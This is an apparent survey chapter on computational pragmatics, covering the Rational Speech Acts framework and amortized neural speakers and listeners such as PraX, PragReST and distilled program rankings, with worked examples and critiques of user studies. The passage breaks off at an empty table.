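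Identifying what is distinctive about the target doesn't require a deep network either. Let t be 1 if an object is in the target and 0 if not, and let d be the same for the other scene. Then max(0, t − d) is 1 for objects that appear only in the target and 0 for all others. A single rectified linear unit, the standard component of these networks, can compute this, and the compiled speaker had a hidden layer of such units. This isn't conclusive, because the speaker's compressed description of each scene may have failed to separate some objects, but easy training pairs seem the more likely cause.

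White, Mu and Goodman (2020), in *Learning to refer informatively by amortizing pragmatic reasoning*, kept the design of the network fixed and changed what it learned from. All of their context-aware speakers saw the target and two distractors. One imitated the descriptions in the data. Another, the amortized speaker, produced a description, passed it to a fixed listener network, and adjusted its weights to reduce

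$$-\log L_0(w \mid u) + C(u)$$

This is the quantity S1 trades off, with the sign reversed and without the denominator, so training doesn't require considering alternatives. On the color data of Monroe and colleagues, the amortized speaker reached 94%, the best of any speaker tested. The imitator did only somewhat better than a context-blind captioner, which reached 67%. The amortized speaker and the imitator have the same architecture, so the difference between them has to come from the training signal.

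However, this experiment tested the amortized speaker on other neural listeners, not on people. Its utterances even scored higher than descriptions written by humans, which suggests that it had learned what neural listeners respond to. Its language also drifted from ordinary English, and White and colleagues could not tell whether people would have understood it.

Another speaker's only training signal was whether the listener had picked the right object. This speaker did no better than the context-blind captioner on a data set of synthetic shapes and failed to learn on colors. A right-or-wrong signal contains much less information than a listener's probabilities, which training can trace back to individual words.

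### How PraX builds its training data

Vaduguru, Fried and Pu (2023) introduced PraX in *Generating Pragmatic Examples to Train Neural Program Synthesizers*. The method trains a listener for programming by example, where the programs are regular expressions of the kind that people ask about on programming forums. A user can give strings that the expression should match and strings that it should reject.

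The method needs a speaker network and a listener network to begin with. Both start from ByT5-small, a pretrained language model that processes text one byte at a time. Vaduguru and colleagues sampled 100,000 regular expressions and generated three sets of random examples for each. The listener learned to produce the expression from the examples, and the speaker learned to produce the next example from the expression and any earlier examples. PraX then improves both networks in rounds:

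1. Draw 1,024 new target expressions.
2. For each target, sample candidate examples from the speaker and rival expressions from the listener, given the examples chosen so far. Discard candidate examples that contradict the target and rivals that contradict the chosen examples.
3. Run the target and every rival on every candidate example to fill in a small lexicon, and compute L0 and S1 from it.
4. Add the candidate with the highest S1 probability for the target, then return to step 2 until there are ten examples.
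5. Fine-tune the original speaker and listener on all the pairs collected in this and earlier rounds.

The third step applies the calculation from the four-string example to a sample of the domain. Suppose the target is `0+1{1}` and the speaker proposes 01 and 001. If the listener proposes all three other patterns as rivals, S1 favours 01 by 0.60 to 0.40. If the listener omits `0{2}1+`, the two strings tie, because each then matches the target and one rival. A useful choice therefore depends on the listener proposing the right rivals.

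PraX fills the table with rival patterns from the listener it is training, so they are plausible under the current listener given the earlier examples. Each new example has to separate the target from these rivals. PraX deliberately generates difficult cases and updates them as the listener improves, whereas the compiled speaker had mostly seen random pairs that needed no separating. To keep the candidates varied, PraX samples 250 from each of four networks: the current and original versions of the speaker and listener.

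Choosing the top-scoring example, rather than sampling one in proportion to S1, tends to make the listener overconfident, as in the four-pattern case. Random candidates reduce this effect, but PraX still trains its listener for a speaker with a very high alpha. The listener's first guess may well be right even when its confidence is too high.

Vaduguru and colleagues ran up to 20 rounds and kept the version that did best on 40 sets of examples written by people. The paper gives the best number of rounds as five in one place and four in another. PraX trains its networks without human examples, but uses these 40 sets to choose the number of rounds.

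### The user study

Eleven computer science graduate students tested the result. For each target expression, a student used up to ten examples to describe it to a synthesizer, seeing the synthesizer's best guess after each one. The students described 340 expressions, divided among three listeners, and weren't told which listener they were using.

The literal listener was the original network, trained only on random examples. A second listener had been fine-tuned on 400 expressions with examples that people had chosen to explain them to another person. These were good examples: for 80% of the full set of 440 expressions, two other people both picked the right expression out of five. The results, with standard errors in brackets, were:

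| Listener | First guess right within ten turns | Right answer in top ten within ten turns | First guess right, averaged over turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal | 0.434 (0.047) | 0.522 (0.047) | 0.233 (0.028) |
| Fine-tuned on human examples | 0.587 (0.047) | 0.623 (0.047) | 0.349 (0.032) |
| PraX | 0.661 (0.043) | 0.703 (0.042) | 0.373 (0.028) |

PraX's lead of about 23 percentage points over the literal listener is roughly 3.5 times the standard error of the difference. Its lead of seven points over the listener fine-tuned on human examples is only slightly larger than one standard error, so those two listeners could easily be equally good. These calculations treat the 340 expressions as independent, but only eleven people supplied the examples, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

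Matching the human-trained listener is still a useful result, because simulated examples are cheaper. However, PraX was trained on 5,120 expressions and the human-trained listener on 400. To check whether this difference fully explained PraX's performance, Vaduguru and colleagues fine-tuned the original listener on just 400 expressions with examples from the fifth round, and report that this also produced a strong model.

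They also tested whether multiple rounds matter. A single-round version generated examples for 5,120 expressions with the original networks and updated the listener once. When given the examples from the user study in the order people had typed them, it did worse than the version trained over several rounds. This replay is less realistic than a live test because users had chosen each example after seeing a different system's guess, but the result supports the idea that better rivals produce better training data. Over the rounds, the speaker also assigned higher probability to examples written by people, although it had never trained on any.

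### Whether PraX shows that amortization works

Vaduguru and colleagues contrast their result with that of the compiled speaker, saying that amortization failed to match explicit reasoning for image captions but is effective for programming by example. The two findings are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Andreas and Klein compared their network with a speaker that reasoned at test time, and the network did worse. In the PraX study, no participant used a listener that ran the recursion over sampled alternatives for each query. The study therefore shows that an amortized listener can outperform one trained on random examples, but not whether explicit reasoning would have outperformed both.

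The study also can't show how close PraX comes to L1. Computing L1 exactly requires considering every expression and every possible string, which is infeasible in this domain, so there is no exact posterior to use in measuring KL divergence. A listener could help users more because it approximates L1 better, or because it departs from L1 in ways that suit real people. The study establishes that PraX is useful, but testing its fidelity to L1 would require a domain small enough to run the full recursion.

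The comparison is further complicated by the baseline, the original network, which Vaduguru and colleagues describe as an approximation of L0 but trained on randomly chosen examples that fit the target. The loss identity implies that such a network approaches the posterior for a speaker who chooses at random, which differs from L0. After the string 01, for example, this posterior gives `0+1{1}` a probability of 0.67, while L0 gives it 0.5.

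One of the paper's examples fits this reading. A user wanted `[A-Z]{1,}i{2,4}`, which matches one or more capital letters followed by two to four i's, and typed strings such as "Aiii" and "BBiiii". The literal listener guessed a pattern that allowed only As or only Bs before the i's. That guess would be sensible if the speaker picked letters at random, because random capitals would rarely all be As and Bs, but a person types A and B to stand for any letter. PraX found the intended pattern. So the 23-point gain measures the benefit of replacing a random speaker with an informative one, which differs slightly from the benefit of adding pragmatics to a literal listener.

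PraX also does more at test time than a single pass through a network. For each query it samples 500 programs, runs them to discard those that contradict the user's examples, and ranks the rest by their probability under the listener. The pragmatic part is still amortized, because PraX never computes a speaker or considers alternative examples at this stage. But running the programs catches many errors, and the compiled speaker had no comparable way to check its captions, which may explain some of the difference in their success.

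### Language models trained through simulated communication

Large language models have an advantage over these small networks because they have already trained on enormous amounts of text by people who chose their words with a listener in mind. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) tested several of them on a party game in which one player gives a clue to a point on a scale and the other has to locate it. The strongest models interpreted clues about as accurately as people, without recursion or written reasoning. They had more trouble giving clues, and on that task computing RSA at test time improved significantly on both direct answers and ordinary step-by-step reasoning. General training had apparently prepared the models better for the listener's task than for the speaker's.

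In *Foresight Optimization for Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on moves computed with RSA. Their data set contains 15,000 dialogues in which a speaker reveals one feature of a target object per turn and a listener narrows down the candidates. Bayesian inference determined which feature the speaker mentioned and which objects the listener selected. Two larger language models, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then put these moves into words.

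In Wang and colleagues' illustration, the speaker says "circle" when three objects are circles. A literal listener would keep all three, but a listener who expects a rational speaker rules out the rough one, presumably because "rough" would have identified it more directly. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B on the dialogues, then trained them with reinforcement learning in which the models played both speaker and listener.

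This data set avoids the main limitation of the PraX study. It has few enough objects to compute the recursion, so a researcher could compare the trained listener's beliefs with the exact posterior at every turn. The reinforcement learning reward, however, depends on whether the players find the target and how many turns they need compared with the minimum for rational players. A model can earn that reward by making the right final choice even if its probabilities are badly calibrated.

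Other recent methods resemble PraX more closely. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, trained a speaker to explain an image classifier's decisions. The speaker lists claims about an image, such as the presence of a particular finding in a chest X-ray, and a listener has to infer the classifier's prediction from them alone. In each round, they ranked sampled explanations by truthfulness and usefulness to the listener, trained the speaker to prefer the higher-ranked explanation in each pair, and refitted the listener to the new speaker's output. The refitting step is the standard way to train an amortized listener, with the current speaker in place of S1. In their user study, the explanations improved people's performance too.

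Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, also trained a speaker on ranked pairs, for games in which it repeatedly describes the same four images. They sampled four descriptions at each step and had a listener model guess the image from each. They ranked the shortest description that led to a correct guess above every longer one and every one that failed. In games with human listeners and photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter over a game, while success rose by about 15%.

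When the preference covered only success, the speaker's messages grew 7% longer, and when it covered only brevity, the speaker often failed to communicate. Success and brevity correspond to informativeness and cost, the two terms in S1's utility, and this experiment is good evidence that omitting either one in training produces the wrong behaviour.

Researchers are still studying which type of feedback works best. *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) trains a model to predict where a person would look while interpreting a description, and rewards the speaker according to those predictions. This speaker produced much more pragmatic descriptions than one that learned only from whether the listener chose correctly. White and colleagues had found the same weakness in right-or-wrong feedback six years earlier, with far smaller networks. Training on preference pairs in the repeated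 games did succeed using correct and incorrect guesses, but the pairs compared several descriptions of the same image, which gives the speaker more information than a single success or failure.

### PragReST and reasoning in words

PragReST addresses everyday implied meaning rather than reference games. In a typical benchmark question, a man who is late for an interview tells his wife that the shirt he wants to wear is creased. The model has to recognize that he is asking her to iron it. No lexicon covers such cases, and nobody can list everything he might have said instead.

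In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) have a language model write its own training problems. For Qwen3-14B, they paired each of 1,000 everyday topics with six kinds of pragmatic inference, and the model wrote a situation, a question and a reference answer for each of the 6,000 combinations. The untrained model then judged the quality of the problems, and the researchers kept the better half.

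Next, the model answered these 3,000 problems with a detailed instruction to consider what the speaker would probably have said if she had meant something else, and to use the contrast to infer what she did mean. The model thus makes in prose the comparison that S1 and L1 make with numbers, and it comes up with the alternatives itself. Park and colleagues kept 2,816 responses that the model judged correct, and set 57 of them aside for validation. They then fine-tuned the model to produce the same reasoning and answers without the instruction.

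A final stage used reinforcement learning. The model produced eight responses to each remaining problem, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. A correct answer was worth two points, and following the required format was worth up to one.

To find out whether comparing alternatives was important, Park and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with an instruction to consider context and intention but not alternative utterances. Accuracy for Qwen3-14B on three benchmarks was:

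| Model | PragMega | Ludwig | MetoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.66% | 82.67% | 71.77% |
| Trained without alternatives | 84.62% | 84.33% | 76.15% |
| PragReST | 85.80% | 86.50% | 80.31% |
| People | 86.37% | 86.20% | 80.00% |

PragMega covers several types of implied meaning, Ludwig tests whether a model can tell if an indirect reply means yes or no, and MetoQA tests whether it can tell what a phrase stands for, such as "blue jacket" for a sailor. PragReST gained an average of 5.5 percentage points, and training without alternatives gained 3.0. More than half of the improvement therefore came from practice on problems the model wrote itself, regardless of the style of reasoning.

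The remaining 2.5 points are the evidence that comparing alternatives helps, and more than half of that difference comes from MetoQA. On PragMega the two trained models differ by 1.2 points, while each score has a standard error of about 2.7. Three repeated runs of PragReST gained an average of 4.9 points over the untrained model, slightly less than the run in the table. The paper reports no repeated runs for the version without alternatives.

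The remaining mistakes give the idea some further support. On PragMega, errors from missing the speaker's intention fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal readings from 30 to 15. Errors in which the model inferred more than the situation supported did not decrease. Another language model labeled the errors, though it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another.

The model's own judgment limits the quality of the training data. In a check of 100 answers, its verdicts matched people's 80% of the time. If the model misinterprets a situation both when writing the reference answer and when judging a response, the mistake enters the training data as a correct example. Simulated speakers in reference games have a similar problem when they omit an alternative, but a researcher can at least inspect their tables.

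Park and colleagues say that training leads the model to "internalize" counterfactual reasoning. The model learns to make comparisons with alternatives without being instructed to, but it still writes out its reasoning before answering. The format reward requires a separate block of reasoning before the answer, and these blocks contain more comparisons with alternatives after training than before.

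PragReST is only partly amortized by the definition used for amortized listeners. After training, the model no longer needs the long instruction, but it still works through alternatives for every new question, in responses that could be up to 1,536 tokens (pieces of words) long during reinforcement learning. A model trained only on the final answers, with the reasoning deleted, would be closer to the compiled speaker. Comparing it with PragReST would show how much of the improvement remains when the model has to answer immediately, but none of the paper's training variants omits the reasoning.

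## Distilling the listener into a single ranking

PraX and the other trained listeners compute an answer from the user's utterances. Pu and colleagues tested how much of that computation a listener for programming by example can leave out. Their listener stores one ranking of all the programs in the domain and uses it whatever examples the user gives. When a user types some examples, an ordinary synthesizer finds the programs that fit them, and the listener returns the highest-ranked one.

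This seems too crude to imitate L1. For a single example, though, it gives exactly L1's order. For several examples it is an approximation.

### Fitting the ranking

The training data are records of how exact L1 orders the programs that fit each series of examples chosen by S1. In the four-pattern game, the records for one example are:

| String | L1's order of the patterns that match |
|---|---|
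| 0 | `0{1}`, `0+1*` |
| 01 | `0+1{1}`, `0+1*` |
| 001 | `0{2}1+`, `0+1{1}`, `0+1*` |
| 00 | `0+1*` |

The task is to merge these partial orders into one list, which is easy in this example. `0{2}1+` must come before `0+1{1}`, and `0+1*` must come last. `0{1}` can go anywhere before `0+1*`, because no string that matches it also matches `0{2}1+` or `0+1{1}`.

Pu and colleagues fit the list in two ways. The first, which they call annealing, starts from a random order. It repeatedly draws a record, picks two programs from it, and swaps them in the list if their order there contradicts the record. Suppose the list starts as `0+1*`, `0+1{1}`, `0{2}1+`, `0{1}`. Picking `0{2}1+` and `0+1*` from the third record swaps the first and third entries. Picking `0{1}` and `0+1*` from the first record then swaps those two, and the list agrees with every record. In larger domains some records contradict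 each other, so the swaps never stop, and the procedure ends when their rate levels off.

The second way is to train a small neural network that gives each program w a score s(w). For a pair in which L1 ranks w₁ above w₂, the loss is

$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(w_1) - s(w_2))}}$$

which approaches zero as the first score rises above the second. For the grid patterns, the network's input is a list of the grammar rules that generate the program, encoded as 84 zeros and ones. It has three hidden layers of 128 units, or about 44,000 parameters. Pu and colleagues train ten such networks and average their scores.

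An explicit list can place a program only by comparing it with others, and the grid domain has about 160 million pairs of programs. The network can generalize from one program to another that uses similar rules, but it needs enough programs to learn from.

Both methods discard L1's probabilities. After the string 01, L1 assigns 74% probability to `0+1{1}`, but the record stores only that this pattern ranks first. If every record ranks one program above another, the loss keeps pushing their scores apart, however close their probabilities were under L1. The trained listener therefore has a first choice but no usable measure of confidence. Training each comparison on L1's probabilities instead would fix this for single examples. The best gap between the scores of `0+1{1}` and `0+1*` would then be L1's log odds, log 2.8.

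### Why one ranking is exact for a single utterance

Pu and colleagues prove that with a true/false lexicon and one utterance, every listener in the recursion has a fixed ranking of hypotheses. Any two hypotheses keep the same order for every utterance they both fit. The short proof below adds alpha, costs and a prior to theirs.

Start with L0, writing Z(u) for its denominator:

$$L_0(w \mid u) = \frac{M[u,w]\,P(w)}{Z(u)}$$

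S1 raises this to the power alpha, multiplies it by a factor for the cost of u, and normalizes over utterances separately for each w. The prior P(w) is the same for every utterance, so it cancels. Since M contains only zeros and ones, raising it to a power changes nothing. That leaves

$$S_1(u \mid w) = M[u,w]\,g(u)\,c(w)$$

with

$$g(u) = Z(u)^{-\alpha}\,e^{-\alpha C(u)}, \qquad c(w) = \frac{1}{\sum_{u'} M[u',w]\,g(u')}$$

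The speaker is the lexicon times a row factor that depends only on the utterance and a column factor that depends only on the hypothesis. Applying Bayes' rule cancels the row factor:

$$L_1(w \mid u) = \frac{M[u,w]\,P(w)\,c(w)}{\sum_{w'} M[u,w']\,P(w')\,c(w')}$$

When two hypotheses both fit u, M is 1 for each, so their order depends only on P(w)c(w), which is the same for every utterance. L1 is again the lexicon times a row factor and a column factor, so the same steps apply to later speakers and listeners at any depth.

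The theorem of Pu and colleagues concerns the order of hypotheses, but for one utterance the last formula also gives the whole posterior from one number per hypothesis. It is the formula for L0 with P(w)c(w) in place of the prior, so the pragmatic listener for that utterance is a literal listener with a revised prior.

In the four-pattern game with a flat prior and alpha = 1, c(w) is one divided by the column sum of L0:

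| | `0{1}` | `0+1{1}` | `0{2}1+` | `0+1*` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Column sum of L0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 2.33 |
| Weight c(w) | 2 | 1.2 | 3 | 0.43 |
| Revised prior | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

These four weights reproduce every entry of the L1 table. The string 01 fits `0+1{1}` and `0+1*`, so L1 gives `0+1{1}` a probability of 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.43) = 0.74. The string 001 fits both of those patterns and `0{2}1+`, which gets 3 / (1.2 + 3 + 0.43) = 0.65. Dividing 1.2 by 0.43 gives the earlier factor of 2.8 between `0+1{1}` and `0+1*`.

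A pattern has a large column sum, and therefore a small weight, if many strings would lead a literal listener to it. If one pattern matches every string that another matches and some more, its column sum is larger, so with a flat prior it always ranks below the narrower pattern. L1 therefore prefers specific programs without being explicitly programmed to do so.

Distillation is therefore unnecessary for single examples. Two passes over the lexicon give the weights, a list of 17,976 numbers for the grid domain. Distillation is worth considering only for series of examples, where the theorem does not hold.

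Pu and colleagues checked the theorem on 10,000 random lexicons with between 10 and 20 rows and columns, continuing the recursion through 100 listeners, and found a ranking every time. The ranking can change with depth, although in the four-pattern game one more round of speaker and listener moves the weights to 2.43, 1.20, 4.63 and 0.28 and keeps the same order. In further simulations with random lexicons, more than 80% of the pairwise orders that eventually became stable had already formed at L1. Pu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason people reason no deeper.

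### Graded meanings and changing contexts

The proof relies on M being 1 for every hypothesis that fits. Many words apply by degrees, and for these a single ranking can fail. Suppose "green" fits a teal patch to degree 0.6 and a navy patch to degree 0.1, while "blue" fits them to degrees 0.4 and 0.9. L1 assigns probability 0.81 to the teal patch after "green" and 0.76 to the navy patch after "blue", so no fixed order of the two patches puts the more probable patch first for both words.

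The column factors still exist in this case, and with alpha = 1, L1 is still the literal listener with a revised prior, but the graded lexicon now multiplies that prior by different amounts for different hypotheses. Rescaling the rows and columns of a table in turn is called Sinkhorn scaling. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) uses it to compute how a teacher and a learner should coordinate. The scaling leaves certain ratios of entries unchanged, and *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* (2018) shows that tables with the same ratios lead to the same result. For the two patches, the ratio is (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.4) = 13.5 in both the lexicon and L1. In a true/false lexicon, the ratio is 1 whenever two utterances both fit two hypotheses, which is why the choice of utterance drops out of the comparison between those hypotheses.

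Reference games raise a separate difficulty because the objects change from round to round. The synthesizer's set of regular expressions is the same for every user, so each expression can keep its weight, but an object's weight depends on what else is in view. With a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, the blue square has weight 1 and the blue circle has weight 2/3, which gives the blue square the familiar probability of 0.6 when the listener hears "blue". Replacing the green square with a green circle reverses the two weights, because "square" now identifies the blue square. A speaker who says "blue" then means the blue circle with probability 0.6.

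A network that plays reference games therefore has to compute the weights afresh for each context. It must count how many objects in view each word fits, then, for each object, add up the reciprocals of those counts over the words that fit it. This calculation is modest, but a network will learn it only if its training data contains contexts in which the weights differ. Pu and colleagues propose that people, too, might store pragmatic rankings distilled from past reasoning. The proposal suits a fixed stock of hypotheses better than reference games, where one new object can reverse the order of the other two.

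### Several examples create cycles

With a series of examples, the row factors still cancel, but each turn contributes its own column factor. With a flat prior and alpha = 1,

$$L_1(w \mid u_1,\dots,u_n) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} M[u_i,w]\,c_i(w), \qquad c_i(w) = \frac{1}{\sum_{u'} L_0(w \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1},u')}$$

The factor for turn i depends on the examples up to turn i − 1, so the order of the surviving programs is set before the user gives example i. That example only removes some of the programs, but the order can be different at the next turn.

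In the four-pattern game, the weights for the second turn after the string 01 are 1 for `0+1{1}` and 1/3 for `0+1*`. Multiplying them by the original weights gives 1.2 and 0.14, and hence the earlier 0.89 for `0+1{1}` after 01 and 001. This changes the odds but not the order of the patterns. A single ranking gives L1's order for every series of strings in this game.

That does not hold in general. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* works through a game with a row of four cells. The speaker has an unbroken block of filled cells in mind and reveals one cell at a time. If she reveals that cell 2 is filled, and then that cell 3 is, L1 assigns probability 0.28 to the block covering cells 1 to 3 and 0.21 to the block covering cells 2 to 4.

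The difference arises at the second turn. A speaker who meant cells 2 to 4 could have revealed that cell 4 was filled, which would have left only two possible blocks. A speaker who meant cells 1 to 3 had no option as informative, since revealing cell 1 would have left three. The first speaker is therefore less likely than the second to choose cell 3. If the same two cells are revealed in the opposite order, the two probabilities swap, because the row is symmetrical.

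Pu and colleagues call such a reversal a cycle, and a single ranking must get one of the two cases wrong. In this game the error would be harmless, because L1's first choice is the block of cells 2 and 3 in both cases, with probability 0.31. Cycles matter to a user only if they involve the top-ranked program. According to Pu and colleagues, the number of cycles in the recorded rankings limits how well any single ranking can do, but they leave open how to predict that number from the lexicon.

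### The live study

Pu and colleagues built a synthesizer from the annealed list for their larger domain of 3,500 regular expressions. Eight people from their institution each tried to communicate four target expressions to this synthesizer and to L0, without being told which was which. They saw the synthesizer's best guess after each string and could give up at any point.

Eight people each attempted four expressions with each synthesizer. They succeeded in 93.75% of attempts with the ranking and 65.63% with L0, which correspond to 30 and 21 successes out of 32. The results caption gives the number of expressions as 24, which cannot be right because neither percentage is possible with 24 attempts.

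The difference of 28 percentage points is about three times its standard error if the attempts are treated as independent. They came from only eight people, so the real uncertainty is larger, but the ranking very probably helps. The study can't show how much exact L1 would have helped, because it was too slow to include.

L0 is also a weak baseline in this setting. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis*, Vaithilingam, Pu and Glassman (2023) had tested exact L1 against L0 with 30 participants on a smaller domain of 350 expressions. Half the participants could give only strings that the target matched, and they succeeded in 57 of 60 attempts with L1 and 29 of 60 with L0. The other half could also give strings that the target rejected, and they succeeded in 98% of attempts with L1 and 97% with L0.

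The contrast arises because `[01]*` matches every string of 0s and 1s. A string that the target doesn't match eliminates it at once, but no matching string can, so L0 may go on guessing it or some other loose pattern indefinitely when given only matching strings. Participants restricted to matching strings ran out of new strings to offer L0 in 23% of tasks. L1 deals with the problem by giving loose patterns low weights, and a fixed ranking can do the same by placing them near the bottom. A ranking can therefore capture much of what pragmatic reasoning contributes in this domain.

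### Replaying earlier users' examples

Pu and colleagues compared the rankings with exact L1 in two smaller domains where they could run it, regular expressions and grid patterns. They gave each listener the examples people had typed in earlier studies, in the same order, and counted a game as a success if the listener's first guess was right at any turn. The regular expression examples came from Vaithilingam and colleagues. The grid examples came from *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication*, in which 48 people communicated ten patterns and needed, on average, 2.8 fewer symbols with L1 than with L0.

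In both studies, people had used L1 for some games and L0 for others, so there are four sets of games. The percentages of success were:

| Listener | Grid patterns, users of L1 | Grid patterns, users of L0 | Expressions, users of L1 | Expressions, users of L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact L1 | 91.75 | 74.80 | 81.67 | 88.33 |
| Neural ranking | 86.94 | 78.34 | 28.33 | 35.00 |
| Annealed ranking | 49.82 | 71.65 | 68.33 | 81.67 |
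| L0 | 15.46 | 63.78 | 13.33 | 28.33 |
| Number of games | 291 | 254 | 60 | 60 |

The rankings were more than 100 times as fast as exact L1, even though that version of L1 already stored and reused intermediate results. They took about as long as L0, and nearly all of that time went into finding the programs that fit, which any synthesizer has to do. But collecting the records still requires running the slow recursion for every program in the domain, and Pu and colleagues expect this step to be the bottleneck in larger domains. They suggest that a sampling method such as the one Vaduguru and colleagues use for PraX could supply the records instead.

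Replays are a rough substitute for live use, because the recorded users can't respond to the new listener's guesses. Exact L1 succeeded in 95% of the live attempts with regular expressions but only 82% of the replayed ones, and L0 fell from 48% to 28%. Both listeners break ties at random, which may explain part of the drop. A live game with L0 ended as soon as L0 guessed correctly, even by luck, and in a replay L0 has to guess correctly again within the same few strings.

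The replays also favor exact L1 when the examples come from people who used L1. Those games ended once L1 guessed correctly, so every other listener has to succeed with no more examples than L1 needed. A live user would have typed another string after a wrong guess. Vaithilingam and colleagues found that users gave a median of five examples per task with L0 and two with L1, so replays of the L0 games give every listener more to work with.

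In a 2023 draft of the paper, Pu and colleagues offer a complementary explanation for the smaller gaps on grid patterns from users of L0. Those users had chosen examples that were informative even to a literal listener, so few programs fit the examples, and how a listener ranked those programs hardly mattered. Users of L1 had learned to rely on its particular preferences, so a listener with different preferences does badly on their examples.

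On the grid patterns from users of L0, the neural ranking succeeded in 199 of 254 games and its teacher in 190. A difference of nine games could be due to chance. If it is real, exact L1 isn't the best listener for people who don't choose examples as S1 does.

### How close the rankings come to exact L1

Pu and colleagues conclude that in either domain there is a ranking that comes close to exact L1. The evidence that such a ranking exists is good for the grid patterns but weaker for the regular expressions. On the grid patterns, the neural ranking lost 14 of 291 games relative to L1 with L1's own users, so cycles account for at most about five percentage points for these ten patterns. On the regular expressions, the best ranking lost eight of 60 games, or 13 points, and those losses could come from cycles, from a poor fit or partly from chance.

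The claim is much less secure when it is about a method, because no single method did well in both domains. With users of L1, the annealed list kept 84% of exact L1's success rate on regular expressions and 54% on grid patterns, while the neural score kept 35% on regular expressions and 95% on grid patterns.

Only the human replays showed which method did better in each domain. The 2023 draft had only the annealed list, with the same 49.82% on grid patterns, and the published version added the neural score. Adding a better method is fine, but the paper's claim that rankings match L1 depends on choosing the better of two results in each domain after seeing both.

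Pu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the number of programs. With 17,976 programs there is enough data to train a network and too much for a list, and with 350 the opposite is true. This explanation is plausible and fits the annealed list's good live results with 3,500 expressions. But the two domains differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that size is the cause. Training the neural score on the 3,500 expressions would test this directly, because it would change the size and keep the grammar the same.

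A designer can choose between the network and the list by testing both against the exact L1 before any person uses the system. The exact L1 is available offline, since the training records depend on it. The designer would draw new series of examples from S1 and measure how often each ranking's first choice agrees with L1's. Pu and colleagues already select among their neural networks by their success on simulated examples of this kind.

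The experiments also lack a comparison with a simple handmade ranking. Synthesizers have used such rankings for years, typically putting shorter programs first. Vaithilingam and colleagues ruled out ranking by length in their domain because the shortest expression is always `[01]*`, so they let L0 choose at random. Another obvious ranking puts the expression that matches the fewest strings first. In the four-pattern game, this rule gives the same first choice as L1 for every string.

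*Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* did include such a comparison for the grid patterns, with S1 as the user. A handmade prior that favoured patterns with fewer symbols, and then fewer kinds of symbols, needed an average of 3.8 examples to find the target, compared with 3.34 for exact L1. Since this rough guess at the ranking came so close to L1, distillation may be useful less for its accuracy than for producing a suitable ranking in a new domain without anyone having to guess.

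### Fixed rankings beyond small grammars

A fixed ranking is fully justified when the system chooses the questions. In *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026), the user has a Python program in mind, and the system picks inputs and asks what the program should return for each. Since the user doesn't choose the inputs, there is no pragmatic evidence to draw from what she could have said instead. The right posterior is then a fixed prior restricted to the programs that fit her answers. Pu and colleagues use this same form as an approximation.

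Chan and Cotterell take their prior from a language model. On a benchmark of Python functions, their method raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points over a language model alone. Errors in the prior limited accuracy in their experiments. They also prove that the method returns the wrong program exactly when some group of equivalent programs has a higher prior than the target's group and fits every answer given. Similarly, with a distilled ranking, a user can obtain a low-ranked program only by ruling out every program above it. If she has no examples that do so, the synthesizer will never return it.

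When the user describes a program in ordinary language, there is no fixed list of programs to rank and no true/false lexicon. *Pragmatic Reasoning Improves LLM Code Generation* (Cao, Apel et al., 2025) therefore makes its comparisons separately for each instruction. A language model writes ten candidate programs and then describes what each one does, and these descriptions serve as the alternatives to the user's instruction.

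For each pair of candidate programs, Cao and colleagues measure how much better the user's instruction predicts the first program than the second program's description does. They then swap the programs and measure again, and the candidate with the larger margin wins. The final score combines a candidate's share of wins with how well all the descriptions support it. This method had the best average accuracy in 10 of 12 combinations of language model and benchmark. Like the annealed list, it reduces pragmatic reasoning to comparisons between pairs of programs, but it has to generate the descriptions and repeat the comparisons for every new instruction.

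## Learned listeners for instructions and feedback

When someone tells an assistant what to do, the assistant has to infer which hypothesis about her goal is correct. The goal may be a single outcome, a sequence of actions or a reward function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much she wants it. An assistant that knows her reward function can also act well in situations she never mentioned.

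In a reference game, S1 wants L0 to identify the right object. A person giving instructions cares about what the listener does next. Let s be the situation, R_w(a, s) the reward of action a under hypothesis w, and π₀(a | u, s) the probability that a literal listener takes that action after hearing u. The value of an utterance is the reward it can be expected to produce:

$$V(u,w,s) = \sum_a \pi_0(a \mid u,s)\,R_w(a,s)$$

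The speaker and listener then take their usual forms:

$$S_1(u \mid w,s) = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,V(u,w,s)\big)}{\sum_{u'} \exp\big(\alpha\,V(u',w,s)\big)}, \qquad L_1(w \mid u,s) \propto S_1(u \mid w,s)\,P(w)$$

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, define the speaker this way and add a horizon H, the number of choices the listener will make after hearing her. She can see only the situation in which the listener makes the first choice, so she values an utterance by its reward there plus H − 1 times its average reward over the situations that might come up later.

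### Asking for the same flight in different words

Suppose an assistant books flights for a traveller who cares only about flying JetBlue or only about flying nonstop, and the two preferences are equally likely. Today's list has one JetBlue flight, which leaves at 9:15 and is also the only nonstop flight. She gets the same flight whether she asks for "the JetBlue flight", "the nonstop flight" or "the 9:15". If she is thinking only about today, the three phrases are equally useful to her, and L1 learns nothing about her preference from the one she chooses.

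Now suppose she expects the assistant to book one more trip without asking her. It will have to choose between a JetBlue flight with a stop and another airline's nonstop flight. A literal assistant that heard "JetBlue" picks JetBlue, one that heard "nonstop" picks the nonstop flight, and one that heard "the 9:15" picks at random. If the right flight is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, the values over both trips are:

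| Utterance | She wants JetBlue | She wants nonstop |
|---|---|---|
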